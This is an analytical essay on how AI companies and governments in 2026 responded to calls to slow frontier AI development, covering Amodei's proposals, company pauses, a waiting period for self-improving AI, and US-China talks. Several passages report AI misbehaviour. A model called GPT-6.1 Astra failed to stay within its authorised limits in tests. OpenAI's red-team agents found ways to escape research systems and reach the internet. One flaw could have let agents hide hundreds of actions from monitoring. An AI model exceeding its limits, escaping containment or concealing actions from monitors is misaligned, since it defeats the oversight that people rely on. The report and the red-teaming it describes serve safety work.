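Dario Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, partly because it was helping to build its successors, and he also cited the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he feared that within six to twelve months, similar agents could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought "an extra year or two" of safety research before AI became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger.

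Amodei's first step is for each frontier company to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety rules and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support, since competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

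Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also bring in evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model. If he is right that companies hold back dangerous models on their own, an agreement is less necessary. But in the economic models discussed earlier, firms deciding alone moved faster than a planner would.

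Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed the essay but doubted that research would slow. He suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). A model that a company keeps to itself adds little to the economy, but the company can still use it to help build the next model. Musk's suggestion could hold back economic growth without slowing the research that worried the employees who signed the letter.

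Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but doesn't want the companies to police themselves. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position stands to gain if everyone slows down together, because its rivals then have less chance to overtake it.

### What the companies stopped

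OpenAI and Anthropic each held back training or releases several times in 2026. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported OpenAI's first pause, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives more detail. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers the second. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship model, after Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

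Anthropic announced its August pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company, gives the dates for Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The table also uses Amodei's account of the later delays. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model practises tasks and learns from the results.

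| Company | Date in 2026 | What stopped | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February to June | Release of Mythos | About four months | Released |
| OpenAI | Announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Until August 28 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | – | Restarted August 28 |
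| Anthropic | Announced August 31 | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training | – |
| OpenAI | September 20 to October 1 | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | Training and internal use resumed October 1 |
| OpenAI | Reported September 28 | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date | – |
| Anthropic | From November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Planned for January |
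| Anthropic | In force November 30 | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better | – |

During its September pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems. The agents found ways to escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed those weaknesses before it resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found more weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

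That pilot supports Amodei's case for putting evaluators inside companies, since the evaluators found serious problems that outsiders could not have seen. It also suggests that access alone is not enough. If evaluators can't check the repairs, or can't stop a company from restarting before they do, the company still decides when it is safe to continue.

Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's six-week delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original training schedule, and Anthropic alone will decide when its security is good enough. Amodei announced the delay on November 30, but Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on October 26, before its shares began trading on November 19. Anthropic also released new models on September 22 and November 9.

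The delay is probably real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, as Tech Trenches concedes. Anthropic has also made a bigger commitment than postponing a date. It has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and similar work, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the lost time.

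Investors don't seem to have minded. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed, the largest sum in history, after telling buyers about the delay. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of Amodei's announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

### A waiting period for AI that builds AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed five principles for US legislation. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and a regulator could block dangerous ones. Evaluators inside companies would become compulsory.

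Amodei also wants to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build a better one. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable models, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

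The effect of a fixed wait depends on how fast the research would otherwise go. Suppose each model builds the next one entirely by itself, but must wait before starting.

| Time a model needs to build the next | Generations a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 3.8 |

Anthropic's 14-day wait hardly matters if the research for each model generation takes months. A 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, no matter how fast the models work. If the research takes days, that is about 95% fewer generations than there would be without the wait. In practice, people and older models could keep working during the wait, so the limit would be looser.

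Such a law could still allow explosive growth. If each generation raised economic output by 8%, and firms put it to use at once, 3.8 generations a year would make the economy grow by about 34% a year. The law would also not limit how widely firms used existing models.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a different limit a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, describes it as a shared limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. This limit need not prevent explosive growth either, because such growth doesn't depend on AI being cleverer than people, though the proposal sounds closer to forgoing a technology.

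David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would get rules that suited them. He argues that fixed costs would burden small companies more. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, for example, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. The objection is strong if small companies have to comply, but much weaker if the law covers only models that advance the frontier, because the waiting period would then mostly restrict Anthropic and its closest rivals. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects to that version too, because he expects the large companies to write the rules and then keep others out. He adds that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who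 could shut AI down.

### Why the companies kept going

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The pledge therefore lapses when the race is close, which is also when companies have the most reason to neglect safety. By June, according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had offered to slow down only if every rival did the same.

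Anthropic's November delay went further than either promise required. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead of its rivals would lose half its lead by waiting that long. He also said in October that Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding back Mythos. So companies will sometimes accept a competitive loss for safety, although nobody outside Anthropic can say how large this loss was.

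Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker, the partisan site cited earlier, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Yet on November 30, Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. It isn't necessarily hypocritical to want a rule for everybody but refuse to follow it alone, as the owners of Nottingham's lace machines did when they couldn't agree on shorter hours.

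Competition can also spread safety practices. Amodei writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes this method but argues that Anthropic also encourages others to race by building frontier AI itself. The method probably works best for practices that barely slow a company down, since a rival won't give up months of progress to hire a few more engineers.

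President Trump opposed a slowdown throughout. After Amodei's first essay, Trump said "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). By the end of November, eleven weeks after the essay, Congress had passed none of the laws Amodei wanted.

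### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for AI. None of these measures limits how fast a company may train or release models.

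The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) quotes Trump calling it "morally binding". The outside auditor can provide some verification by telling a company's board whether the controls work. But a company that ignored its auditor would face only embarrassment and perhaps angry investors. If the accord slows companies down, it will be because their own controls reveal a problem, as happened when OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra.

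### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China agreed in late September to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The White House promised the next exchange by November. It called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

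Before Trump travelled to China in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also said the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for an hour on November 19, which may have counted as the promised exchange, but it is unclear whether officials held a separate session. The details of the incident channel were still unsettled that day, according to a Brazilian news report, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

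The leaders agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Neither government announced inspections, which would be hard to design because an outsider watching a missile launch can't tell whether a person or a computer gave the order.

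So far, the dialogue commits the two countries to talk and warn each other, but leaves both free to build AI as fast as they can. A warning channel could still make later restraint easier. If one country's AI caused an accident abroad, a quick explanation might prevent the other from treating it as an attack. But the channel relies on each government to report its own failures, so neither can use it to detect a secret training programme.

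Amodei's own estimates suggest that the United States needs more than this. American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of that lead, and the extra year or two he wanted in September would use up all of it. To lengthen the lead, he supports limits on chip exports to China and better protection against the theft of models, but these measures could make an agreement harder to reach. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the call for a slowdown as an attempt to curb China's AI development, and Bessent said the chip restrictions would continue.

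*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that safety will take far longer. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that put the chance of catastrophe at 75%. He thinks getting the risk very low would require a slowdown of many years, longer than any plausible American lead would last. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China refused, he would have American research resume only as fast as needed to avoid falling behind.

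The disagreement is mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe, which nobody knows. If a year is enough, chip controls and some American restraint might provide that time. If it takes ten years, only an agreement that includes China could, and that agreement would need much stronger verification than a hotline can provide.

### Safety or growth

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, summed up the companies' new position in September as putting safety over growth. That is fair if growth means a company's own expansion, but it would be misleading to conclude that the companies had turned against faster economic growth. Amodei began his first essay with the hope that AI would cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly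 because of its benefits.

Of the two men, only Trump, who refused to slow down, cited growth as a reason. At the summit in Shenzhen, he said AI was bringing "extraordinary prosperity and growth" and promised to oppose any international attempt to control or stifle it (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Both men wanted the growth, but they disagreed about how much danger to accept to get it.

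The pauses were also too short to test how much growth anyone would give up. In an economy growing at 30% a year, a six-week delay would leave output at any later date about 3% lower than without the delay, and an 11-day delay would leave it less than 1% lower. Even these figures assume that a late model delays the whole economy by just as long, although customers kept using the models they already had.

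Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic called for limits on perfectly safe AI, as someone who objected to explosive growth itself would. OpenAI restarted training once it had made its repairs, and Anthropic plans to start pretraining once it is satisfied with its security. Amodei came closest to objecting to growth when he mentioned "serious economic disruption" among the risks of AI. A slower pace might give workers more time to adjust, but his proposed law would measure how dangerous AI models are, not how many jobs they replace.

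The people asking for a slowdown were also a small and unusual group. They understood the technology better than most voters, but many of them owned shares in the companies that would sell it. Even if their fears were sincere, their wealth may have made them less willing than others to forgo it.

Fear of losing control of AI could still hold back growth for a long time, even if nobody wanted less growth. If Lifland's slowdown lasted ten years, the world could forgo the tenfold difference in output calculated earlier.
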